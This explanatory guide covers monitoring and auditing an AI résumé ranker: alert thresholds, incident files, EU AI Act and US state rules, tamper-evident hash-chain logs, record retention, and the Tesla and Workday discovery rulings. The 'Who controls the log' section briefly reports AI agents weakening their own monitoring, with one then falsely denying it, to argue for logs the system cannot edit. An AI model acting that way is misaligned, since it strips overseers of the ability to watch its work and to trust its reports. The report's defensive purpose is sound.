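An employer that tests every month will sometimes get an alarming result from a tool that treats both groups equally. At the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of staying quiet when there is no real difference. If the twelve monthly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

or about 46%. An employer that makes three comparisons a month, for sex, race and age, runs 36 tests a year, and the figure would rise to 84% if they were all independent. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because the three comparisons use the same applicants.

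The employer could require stronger evidence before it reacts, but then it would miss more real faults. Suppose version 2.2 really advances 30% of group A and 19% of group B, and every month has as many applicants as July.

| Rule for raising an alert | Chance of a false alarm in a year if the groups have equal chances | Chance that one test detects the 30% versus 19% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, z beyond 1.96 | 46% | 53% |
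| Monthly, z beyond 2.87 | 5% | 19% |
| Quarterly, z beyond 1.96 | 19% | 95% |

Quarterly testing looks best in the table because running four tests a year instead of twelve leaves fewer chances for a false alarm, and each test covers three times as many applicants, which makes a real gap easier to detect. But the employer waits three months for each result. In that time, the tool keeps about 33 more people in group B off the first page than it would if group B reached it at group A's rate.

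The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed fault would do. If the only response to an alert is to switch the tool off, an employer will want few false alarms, but a less disruptive response allows a more sensitive threshold. The employer could have an analyst spend a day investigating any result beyond 1.96, and suspend the tool if the result goes beyond 2.87 or the analyst confirms a fault. July's figures would then lead to a day's work, which seems about right for evidence of that strength.

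The employer should write these thresholds down before it sees any results. After July, a manager could argue that 2.04 is hardly different from 1.96, or that a month with 300 applicants is too small to count. Both arguments are reasonable, but if the manager first makes them after seeing the results, nobody reading the file can tell whether the manager believes them or just wants the tool to pass. The written rule should name the measure, the data, the threshold, the response, and who must respond by when. If the rule turns out to work badly, the employer can change it for future months and record the reason.

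### From alert to closure

Suppose the employer takes the July alert seriously and the investigation finds a real fault. A complete file could look like this.

| Step | What happens | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | On August 3 the July figures cross the threshold | The figures and underlying data, the tool's version, the threshold in force, and when someone opened the alert |
| Severity | The employer rates the finding high because the tool is still ranking applicants | The rating, the scale and the reasons |
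| Owner | The manager with authority to stop the tool takes charge | The manager's name, the date and a deadline |
| Investigation | An analyst compares versions 2.1 and 2.2 on the same résumés | Every test, including those that found nothing, and the vendor's answers |
| Decision | The manager suspends the ranking, and recruiters read résumés in order of arrival | The options, the choice, who made it and why |
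| Fix | The vendor changes how the tool scores career gaps and ships version 2.3 | The exact change, the version number and the date it went live |
| Retest | A second analyst repeats the comparison and adds new résumés | The results, and a pass mark that predates the fix |
| Sign-off | Someone other than the owner closes the finding | The person's name, the date, the evidence reviewed and any remaining risk |

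The analyst can test whether the update caused the gap without waiting for more applicants, by running the 3,000 résumés from the spring audit, which came from people whose group is known, through version 2.2. Version 2.1 put 850 of them on the first page, so version 2.2 is given the same number of places. Suppose 650 now go to group A and 200 to group B. The impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.62, and the update must be responsible because only the version has changed. The analyst can then add or remove career gaps in some of the résumés to see whether the new version penalises them more heavily.

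The decision should also cover people the tool has already ranked. Version 2.3 does not help applicants version 2.2 put on the second page in July. The employer could rerank the summer's applicants and contact those who should have been on the first page, at least for vacancies that are still open. If the employer decides against this, it should record why.

One good month after the fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. The employer investigated July because its results looked bad, and an unusually bad month is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody changes anything. A monthly test also has a 47% chance of missing a gap as large as the one in the table above. The second analyst therefore needs the larger set of old résumés, as well as new ones in case the vendor adjusted version 2.3 until it passed on the old set.

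Many alerts will be false, and it is correct to close those without a fix. The record of that decision needs to include the result, the explanations the analyst considered, the evidence for the one chosen, the name of the person who decided, and what would reopen the question. For example, the analyst might write that version 2.2 gave the two groups almost the same rates on 3,000 old résumés, that July's gap was therefore probably chance, and that a second alert before November would reopen the case. If that turns out to be wrong, the record at least shows that a careful person could have made the same decision. A note reading "reviewed, no action" isn't enough, because it would look the same whether somebody spent ten seconds or a week on the problem.

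### Monitoring and incident reporting in the EU

If the vendor also sold its ranker in Europe, the EU AI Act would eventually require it to monitor the tool. The Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools. The European Commission's *Article 72*, an official copy of the amended text, requires the vendor of such a system to actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. The vendor must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. Much of the data has to come from deployers, since a vendor may never learn which applicants got an interview or which group they belonged to.

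The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a vendor to report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it occurred as soon as the vendor establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The vendor must also meet final deadlines, which run from the day it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident under Article 73 | Latest date for the report |
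|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |
| A death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

The vendor may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor that overwrites version 2.2 while looking for the fault could breach this rule, even if it only wants to protect applicants. Suspending the ranking and keeping a copy of that version is safer.

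A biased ranking might count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reports of such incidents as an early warning system and a way to hold vendors accountable. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* indicates that discriminatory recruitment software would be reportable if it significantly affected people's rights on a large scale. One month's figures from one employer would probably fall short, but the same fault at hundreds of the vendor's customers might qualify. A deployer may have to make the report itself. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the vendor's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the vendor, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours.

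The start date of these duties is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. But the postponement names only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, so these duties may already apply.

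Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists both duties as already in force for one group of Annex I products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, disagrees in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

The later dates fit the rest of the law better. The postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring under Article 72 is supposed to check. The Omnibus also largely exempts systems that reach the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even if Article 73 is already in force, a product on sale today would therefore seem to fall outside it for now. No provision expressly settles the point, so a vendor of an Annex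 I product that learns of a serious incident should get legal advice instead of assuming it has until 2028.

The EU AI Act's new requirements apply to résumé rankers from December 2, 2027, but an exemption may matter more than the date. A vendor that sells one copy before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who calls this "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, pointed to hiring systems as an example. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private vendor has a reason to describe each later update as minor, and its change records and test results will be the best evidence of whether that is true.

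Vendors also lack much of the official guidance they need to prepare. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. It had not issued its final guidance on serious incidents when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one European standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development.

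### Incident reporting by frontier developers

California and New York have shorter and narrower rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act will give large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, starting January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither law would require the résumé ranker's vendor to report the July figures.

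A developer covered by both laws will in practice have to meet the 72-hour limit for any incident that both define as critical. Three days is too short to find the cause of a complicated failure, so the developer needs to know beforehand who decides whether an alert is reportable and who can reach that person on a weekend.

Companies may hesitate to report because they fear that a report will be taken as an admission of wrongdoing. The EU has tried to reassure developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have their own reporting duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as such an admission. A claimant could still try to use the facts in a report.

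### How monitoring fails

An employer can measure everything in the first table and still miss a fault because nobody reads the alerts. Suppose it runs 40 comparisons a month, one for each combination of vacancy and group. At the 5% level it should expect two false alarms a month, and after half a year the person who receives them may well archive them unopened. Alerts also go to people who have changed jobs. The software that calculates the figures can also break, and the employer may then take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. The monitoring log should therefore record every check that ran, including those that raised no alert. The employer can test the whole process by entering invented figures with an obvious disparity and timing how long it takes someone to respond. An ignored alert may also count against the employer in court.

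A retroactive change to a threshold is harder to spot. If the employer raises its limit from 1.96 to 2.5 on August 4 and applies the new limit to July, its annual summary will show no alerts. It could get the same result by leaving one vacancy out of the figures, or by counting interviews instead of places on the first page. Any of these changes might be an improvement. To let a reviewer check, the employer can calculate the past year's results under the old and new rules and file both. If the change removed exactly one alert, the day after it arrived, the reviewer can ask the employer to explain the timing.

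Findings also get closed without a retest, often because the employer's ticketing system counts the vendor's update as resolving them. The update could have fixed the problem with career gaps while making something else worse, or the employer's own settings could have caused part of the problem. This is possible even if the vendor writes in its release notes, and believes, that version 2.3 "improves fairness". If version 2.3 goes live on August 20 and somebody closes the finding that afternoon, the file shows only that the employer installed an update.

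## Keeping an audit trail that can be trusted

Suppose the rejected applicant applied for a customer-support job in July and complains in September. By then the employer is using version 2.3, and the recruiter who handled the vacancy has left. Running her résumé again would only show how version 2.3 ranks her. The employer needs records from July to find out how version 2.2 handled it and what people did with the result.

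### What to record about one decision

| Item | Record of the July ranking | What the employer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The file she uploaded and the text the tool extracted from it | Whether the tool misread her job titles |
| Output | A score of 64, which placed her 31st of 90 | Whether she reached the first page |
| Model and prompt version | Ranker 2.2 and, if it uses a language model, version 14 of its instructions | Whether the fault with career gaps could have affected her |
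| Settings | 25 names on each page | Why 31st place wasn't enough |
| Data sources | The job description of July 1 and the vendor's June list of equivalent job titles | What the tool compared her with |
| Human action | A recruiter opened the first page, contacted eight people and never opened the second | Whether anyone considered her |
| Approvals and waivers | The manager's approval of version 2.2, and a waiver allowing its use without a new audit until September 30 | Who accepted the risk of an unaudited version, and why |

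A waiver is a decision to depart from a normal control, in this case the employer's rule that every new version needs an audit. It should have an owner, a reason and an end date. Like an audit report, it can help or hurt the employer in court, because it shows that somebody considered the risk but also that the employer knew version 2.2 had no audit.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record technical events such as inputs, outputs and errors, while many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system, oversee it and correct it. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital where software drafts doctors' notes and some patients with abnormal test results get their follow-up late. To investigate, the hospital needs to know which version of the software drafted the notes and how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly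 any edits.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP would instead look for a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention and where the reviewer can take a problem. A record of which résumés a recruiter opened is better evidence than a ticked box marked "human reviewed".

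### Recording the whole lifecycle

Version number 2.2 is of little use unless another record shows what the vendor changed in that version and who approved it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose logging a system's whole life cycle. A company that trains a general-purpose model would start its log with the sources and licences of its training data, while one that builds on someone else's model would start with the exact version it obtained, the licence terms and the uses it has ruled out.

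When the company adapts the model, it links each new version to the data, prompts and test results behind it, and records who judged it ready for release and on what conditions. At deployment, it logs the settings, who can change or withdraw the system, and whether the release is a pilot or covers everyone. After that, it logs routine checks, complaints, incidents and updates, with the reason for each update.

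The researchers' design for such a log has three layers.

- **Capture.** Small pieces of software called emitters send an entry to the log whenever something relevant happens, such as the end of a training run or a change of settings. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations, which are formal statements such as "we have a licence for this data". Every entry uses the same identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can connect a waiver with the version it covered.
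- **Store.** The entries go into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions.
- **Use.** An auditor checks that nobody has altered the log, picks out the entries for one deployment, compares two versions and exports the relevant part. The log can record the export too, which shows who looked at what.

An industry can add its own rules to this design, such as requiring approval before any release of a high-risk system. If version 2.2 went live on June 9 and the manager approved it on June 12, a simple program could flag the late approval.

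The vendor and the employer each hold part of the résumé ranker's history, and the vendor won't want to hand over its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor publish a signed reference to each relevant entry, with a few non-sensitive details such as the version number and a fingerprint of the model file. The employer copies the reference into its own log. An auditor can later confirm that both logs refer to the same model without seeing the vendor's confidential records.

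The researchers also built a small working version in Python, so the logging is technically feasible. An engineer can attach it to common training software with a few lines of code, and a compliance officer can record an approval without touching the code. It is harder to know whether managers will write honest reasons for their waivers. The researchers leave the question of how developers and auditors use such logs to later studies.

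### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Anyone with the right password can edit an ordinary log file. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a piece of data, makes such edits detectable. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard method with about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. Nobody has publicly found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

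In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash together:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash and $H$ is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy method. It codes each entry as a date and one detail, puts the previous hash in front, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 000.

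| Entry | Code | Previous hash | Number to divide by 997 | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9: version 2.2 goes live | 609 22 | 000 | 00060922 | 105 |
| July 14: the tool ranks the applicant 31st | 714 31 | 105 | 10571431 | 240 |
| August 5: the manager switches the ranking off (00) | 805 00 | 240 | 24080500 | 956 |

In September somebody changes the applicant's rank in the July entry from 31st to 13th, which would put her on the first page and make it look as if a recruiter had seen her résumé and passed over it. An auditor who repeats the calculation now gets 222 for July, but the log has 240, so the auditor knows something is wrong with that entry.

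A more careful forger would also replace 240 with 222. The July entry then passes, but the August entry fails, because its hash should now be 541 and the log still has 956. The forger can replace that hash and every later one to make the whole chain consistent again. Even with a million later entries, a computer could do this in seconds. On its own, a hash chain detects accidents and clumsy edits, but not changes by a forger who controls the whole file.

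**An outside timestamp** makes most such rewrites detectable. On the evening of August 5, the employer sends the latest hash, 956, to an independent service, which signs it together with the date. The service learns nothing about the applicants. If the forger rewrites the chain in September, the new chain ends in 541, which doesn't match the signed 956. The forger can still alter anything written since the last timestamp without being detected, so a busy system might send a hash every hour.

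The timestamp also exposes backdating. An entry written in September but dated July 14 would have to come after entry 956 in the chain, so the auditor could see that it was added after August 5.

Deleting the newest entries is a separate problem. If someone removes the August entry, the June and July entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this works only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end. This is another reason to keep the latest hash outside the company.

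**The choice of hash** also matters. The toy method has only 997 possible results, so two entries that share one are easy to find. An entry for July 24 with the applicant in 28th place (724 28) also gives 240, so a forger could swap it in and the hashes would still match. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute when the log uses SHA-256.

**Signatures** show which party wrote an entry. If the vendor and employer each sign their entries with their own secret key, neither can forge the other's. But a signature can't prove which person used the key, so a signature from a key that a whole team shares is weak evidence of who approved version 2.2.

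### What a hash can't show

A hash chain doesn't detect entries that were false when they were recorded. If a server runs version 2.2 but its settings file still lists 2.1, the log will record version 2.1 for every applicant, and every hash will be correct. The hashes will also be correct if a recruiter marks a résumé as read without reading it.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If a manager approves an exception by telephone and nobody writes it down, the chain has no gap, because the next entry follows the previous one as usual.

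The best protection is to compare the log with records from a separate system. Matching it against the list of applications, as an auditor does with the applicant data, would reveal missing rankings. Comparing the logged version number with the fingerprint of the file on the server would catch the wrong setting. Weekly checks are more useful than a thorough check during a lawsuit because the people who can explain a mismatch are more likely to still be available.

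A dishonest company could also keep two chains, one accurate and one flattering, timestamp both, and later disclose only the flattering one. Both chains would pass every test above. To make this harder, the company can register the chain's first hash with its auditor before the system goes live and send later hashes to the same auditor.

Even a complete and accurate log shows only the order of events. As Ojewale and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that one event caused another. The employer's log would show that version 2.2 went live in June and that group B did worse in July, but the analyst needed the test on 3,000 old résumés to establish that the update was responsible.

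### Who controls the log

The ranker should be able to add entries to its log, but not edit or delete them or turn logging off. If it controls its own log, any fault or intruder that affects the ranker can also affect the evidence of what went wrong. Intruders are no longer the only concern. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work and that one had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

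One solution is to route every request through a separate program, which records the request before passing it on and records the answer on the way back. The ranker has no password for that program or its storage. The log can also include an agent's own summary of what it did, but only for comparison with the separate record.

The engineers who maintain the ranker have a motive to alter a log that reveals their mistakes, so someone outside their team should administer it. Many storage services also offer a write-once setting that prevents even an administrator from deleting a file before a fixed date.

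The employer should decide in advance what to do if the log fails. The employer could stop the ranking until logging resumes, which is reasonable for a hiring tool because recruiters can read résumés themselves for a day. A hospital might prefer to keep a system running and have staff take notes. In either case, the separate program should send an alert when the entries stop.

If the ranker runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor usually controls the log, and in a lawsuit the vendor and employer may blame each other. The employer can ask for a contract term that gives it a daily copy of its own log entries. If the vendor refuses, the employer can ask for a daily copy of the latest hash instead, which would still expose later changes to existing entries.

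### How long the law requires records to last

The EU AI Act treats the ability to log and the duty to keep the logs as separate requirements. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the vendor monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

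Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring tools and doesn't mention waivers or hash chains. A vendor could probably comply with a log that leaves out several rows of the table for the July ranking.

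Whoever controls the logs must keep them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for vendors. Vendors that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires, as the Future of Life Institute also notes. Article 18 requires vendors to keep documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market or goes into service, according to the software company Flux Point Studios.

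In their 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council did not change the wording of these four articles but postponed them along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

California's employment rules already require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, the longest US period compared here. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets a minimum of three years for both vendors and deployers. It covers decisions from January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

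| Rule | Who | What | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 12 | Vendor | A system that can log events automatically | No retention period; the ability must last for the system's lifetime |
| EU, Article 18 | Vendor | Documentation | 10 years after the system reaches the market or goes into service |
| EU, Article 19 | Vendor | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |
| EU, Article 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |
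| California employment rules | Employer | Automated-decision data | 4 years |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Vendor | Records showing compliance, including version numbers, lists of changes and update notices | 3 years after it creates the record |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | Records showing compliance, which may include version numbers and lists of changes | 3 years after the decision |

Under the European retention periods, three years after a ranking the vendor would still have the documents describing how its tool was supposed to work, but both companies might have deleted the log of how it ranked a particular applicant. The six-month minimum for keeping the log of a July ranking ends in January, before many lawsuits begin. An employer that keeps logs only that long would have to argue that six months suits the purpose of a hiring tool, which is difficult if applicants have longer to sue.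 A complaint may oblige the employer to keep the file regardless.

Colorado's retention periods for vendors and employers start on different dates, which creates another gap. Suppose the vendor writes its release notes for a new version in June 2027, and an employer uses that version to reject someone in May 2028. The vendor may discard the notes in June 2030, although the employer must keep its own records of the decision until May 2031. The employer should save a copy of the notes when it receives them.

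The Colorado law gives employers another reason to log versions. Within 30 days of an adverse decision that a covered tool materially influenced, the employer must explain how the applicant can request more information, including the tool's name and, where applicable, its version number. An employer that logged only "résumé ranker" might be unable to answer such a request. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

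### The case for logging less

Employers cannot lawfully satisfy all these rules by keeping everything forever, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the AI Act's six-month period as a legal baseline for retention schedules. An employer needs a reason to keep an identifiable log for longer, and the chance that it will be useful one day is a poor one.

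The conflict is greatest for bias tests, which need data on traits such as race or disability. A new Article 4a lets vendors and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if no other method would work. They must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access to it, and not pass it to other parties. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An employer that corrects a bias in August might therefore have to delete the data needed to check the August calculation.

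The employer can reduce this problem by having a second analyst on its staff repeat the test before the deletion. It can then keep the program, the group totals and both sets of results, none of which needs to identify anyone. Totals for small groups need care, because a total of one may identify someone.

Storage costs are a weaker objection for a hiring tool. At the rate of the spring audit, the employer receives about 13,600 applications a year. If each record takes up 200 kilobytes, four years of records would need about 11 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. The larger expense is securing the records, searching them and paying lawyers to read them. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy chatbot, however, to produce millions of records, too many to examine without software that summarises them and picks out anomalies.

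Keeping only a random sample of records would save money, but a sample is much better for monitoring the tool than for answering individual complaints. If the employer logs one ranking in a hundred, it can still estimate the tool's error rate, but there is a 99% chance that it has no record of the applicant who complains.

A breach is the most serious risk. A complete log would contain thousands of people's work histories, the scores they received and perhaps their explanations of an illness. A hash chain does not keep these secret. The log can also harm the employer's own staff, since a record of every résumé a recruiter opens could be used to time her work. Ojewale and colleagues want access to logs to be legitimate, proportionate and itself auditable, and they prefer recording details about an event to recording its full text.

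### Pseudonyms, deletion and tiered retention

An employer pseudonymises a log by replacing each applicant's name with a code and keeping the list that matches names to codes somewhere else, under another person's control. Someone who steals only the log would then find it harder to identify anyone. The log still counts as personal data under the GDPR, because the employer can reverse the process.

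A plain hash of a name or number makes a bad code. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and see which one matches. A random code avoids this, as does adding a long secret number to the input before hashing it.

Removing the July entry would break the hash chain's link to August, so the usual way to allow deletion is to keep personal data out of the chain. The July entry holds only the date, a code and a hash of the full record, calculated with a secret number used only for that record. The record and the secret number are stored separately. When they are due for deletion, the employer deletes both and adds an entry to the chain giving the date and the reason. The chain still passes every check, and the remaining hash is useless for identifying the applicant.

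The drawback is that a hash can confirm that a document is genuine but can't restore its contents. If the employer deletes a résumé but keeps the secret number, the applicant can supply her own copy and the hash will confirm that it is the same file. Once the secret number is gone too, nobody can check her copy against the hash.

Tiered retention reduces that loss by keeping sensitive and harmless records for different lengths of time. The employer might adopt a schedule like this one and extend any period if someone complains.

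| Records | Who can read them | California jobs | Jobs in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, prompts and the model's full answers | Two named people, who must log a reason | 4 years | 6 months |
| Version, score, position and recruiter's action, under a code | The auditor and the monitoring analyst | 4 years | Until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed |
| Version history, settings, approvals and waivers | Everyone who works on the tool | As long as any decision record that depends on them | 10 years, to match the vendor's documentation |

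For the California jobs, the schedule mostly limits access, because the employer can't delete automated-decision data early. For the European jobs, it also limits the damage from a breach, since a thief would find only the last six months of résumés. The schedule puts an applicant who sues after a year at a disadvantage. The employer could still show which version ranked her, where it placed her and whether a recruiter looked, but not whether the tool had misread her résumé. If the middle tier also kept the job titles and dates that the tool extracted, they would help answer that question, but they might also identify her to anyone who knows her career.

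## Preserving, disclosing and withholding audit records

Once the rejected applicant complains in September, the employer can no longer delete a record just because its retention schedule allows deletion. Under US law, a party must preserve relevant evidence as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even before anyone files one. A complaint from a named person about a particular ranking is a clear sign of a dispute.

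The duty to preserve records might have begun earlier. In August the employer's analyst found that version 2.2 put fewer members of group B on the first page. An employer can know of a fault without expecting a lawsuit. But if the manager wrote that week that somebody was bound to sue, the applicant's lawyer would argue that the duty started that day.

Lawyers usually respond to a dispute with a litigation hold, an instruction to everyone who has relevant records to stop deleting them. This one should cover the July log, the résumé the applicant uploaded, both analysts' test files, and the messages between the recruiters and the manager. Employers can easily forget that the IT department may be about to wipe the account of the recruiter who left, and that the vendor may have the only copy of version 2.2. The employer should ask the vendor in writing to preserve that version, and should keep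 a copy of the letter as evidence that it took reasonable steps.

### When electronic records disappear

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the consequences of losing electronic records. It applies only if the party should have kept the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss prejudices the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".

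The judge may impose harsher penalties only if he or she finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

| What happened | Likely treatment under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The vendor overwrote version 2.2 in early August, before anyone expected a claim | No penalty, because nobody yet had a duty to keep it |
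| Nobody paused automatic deletion, so the employer lost the July log in October, but the vendor has a copy | No penalty, because the copy replaces the log |
| The same deletion, but no copy exists | A remedy in proportion to the harm, such as letting the applicant tell the jury about the missing log |
| After the complaint, a manager deleted messages about version 2.2 to keep them from the applicant's lawyer | The judge may tell the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable, or enter judgment for the applicant |

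Even serious carelessness doesn't justify the penalties in the last row. People rarely admit to destroying evidence, so judges infer intent from the circumstances. Google had let its employees decide whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In the 2023 trial of Epic Games' antitrust claim against the company, the judge told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google.

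An employer can also be harmed by failing to collect data. CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer doesn't keep data on adverse impact, a claimant or an enforcement agency may be able to infer adverse impact from the missing data. An employer that never calculated its selection rates could still face that inference, even though Rule 37(e) would not apply because it covers only information that once existed.

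### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Data that a company says it can't find may still exist. In April 2019 a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. Their experts, with help from an independent hacker, recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, along with traces showing that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla then found its copy. Its lawyer conceded at trial that Tesla had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

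The plaintiffs used the data to show the jury what the car had detected before the crash. Their case was weakened by evidence that the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. On August 1, 2025, the federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

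Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered file contributed to the verdict. But the record of the upload contradicted Tesla's statement that it had no such data. Before an employer tells a court that a ranking log is gone, it should check the vendor's servers, its backups and any record of a transfer.

### What the court withheld in Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, the class action over Workday's screening software, has produced the most detailed federal ruling so far on whether a vendor can withhold its bias tests in discovery.

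The applicants first asked for the tests in 2025. They also asked for the group-membership data Workday had used to evaluate bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). She asked both sides for fuller arguments on the audit documents, but the applicants never filed theirs and renewed the request only in April 2026.

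By then the plaintiffs were asking for the data, code and results of Workday's bias testing. Workday argued that the testing wasn't relevant. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Judge Beeler rejected that objection, finding that the material had "probative value" for the disparate-impact claims even if it was "not the best evidence". But she still let Workday withhold all of it.

The applicants relied on *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. For example, an employer can't hide the date of a meeting by mentioning it in a letter to its lawyer. On this view, code and test results are facts that engineers produced, even if a lawyer was involved. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers, Judge Beeler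 accepted the principle but thought *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004) fitted better. In that case, a court in Georgia held that raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for its tests.

**Business purpose.** The applicants argued that regulations dictated how Workday tested, and that its lawyers were giving business advice. Workday answered with a detailed declaration from an in-house lawyer, who said the company tested to get legal advice, shared the results only with people who needed them for that purpose, and never submitted them to a regulator. Judge Beeler found that this showed "more than mere direction by its attorneys". The weakness of the reasoning is that Workday supplied the evidence about purpose, and the applicants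 could not read the tests to check it.

A party can lose a privilege by giving the protected material to outsiders or using it in its own defence. The applicants argued that Workday had waived its privilege in three ways.

- Workday had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler held that mentioning the existence of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough, and Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased.
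- Workday had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Judge Beeler declined to order that data produced because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled it.
- An external auditor had received test data from 2023 for Spotlight, a tool made by HiredScore. This argument failed too, though other companies shouldn't take much comfort from that. The test took place the year before Workday bought HiredScore, and the ruling on privilege mainly concerned another tool, Candidate Skills Match.

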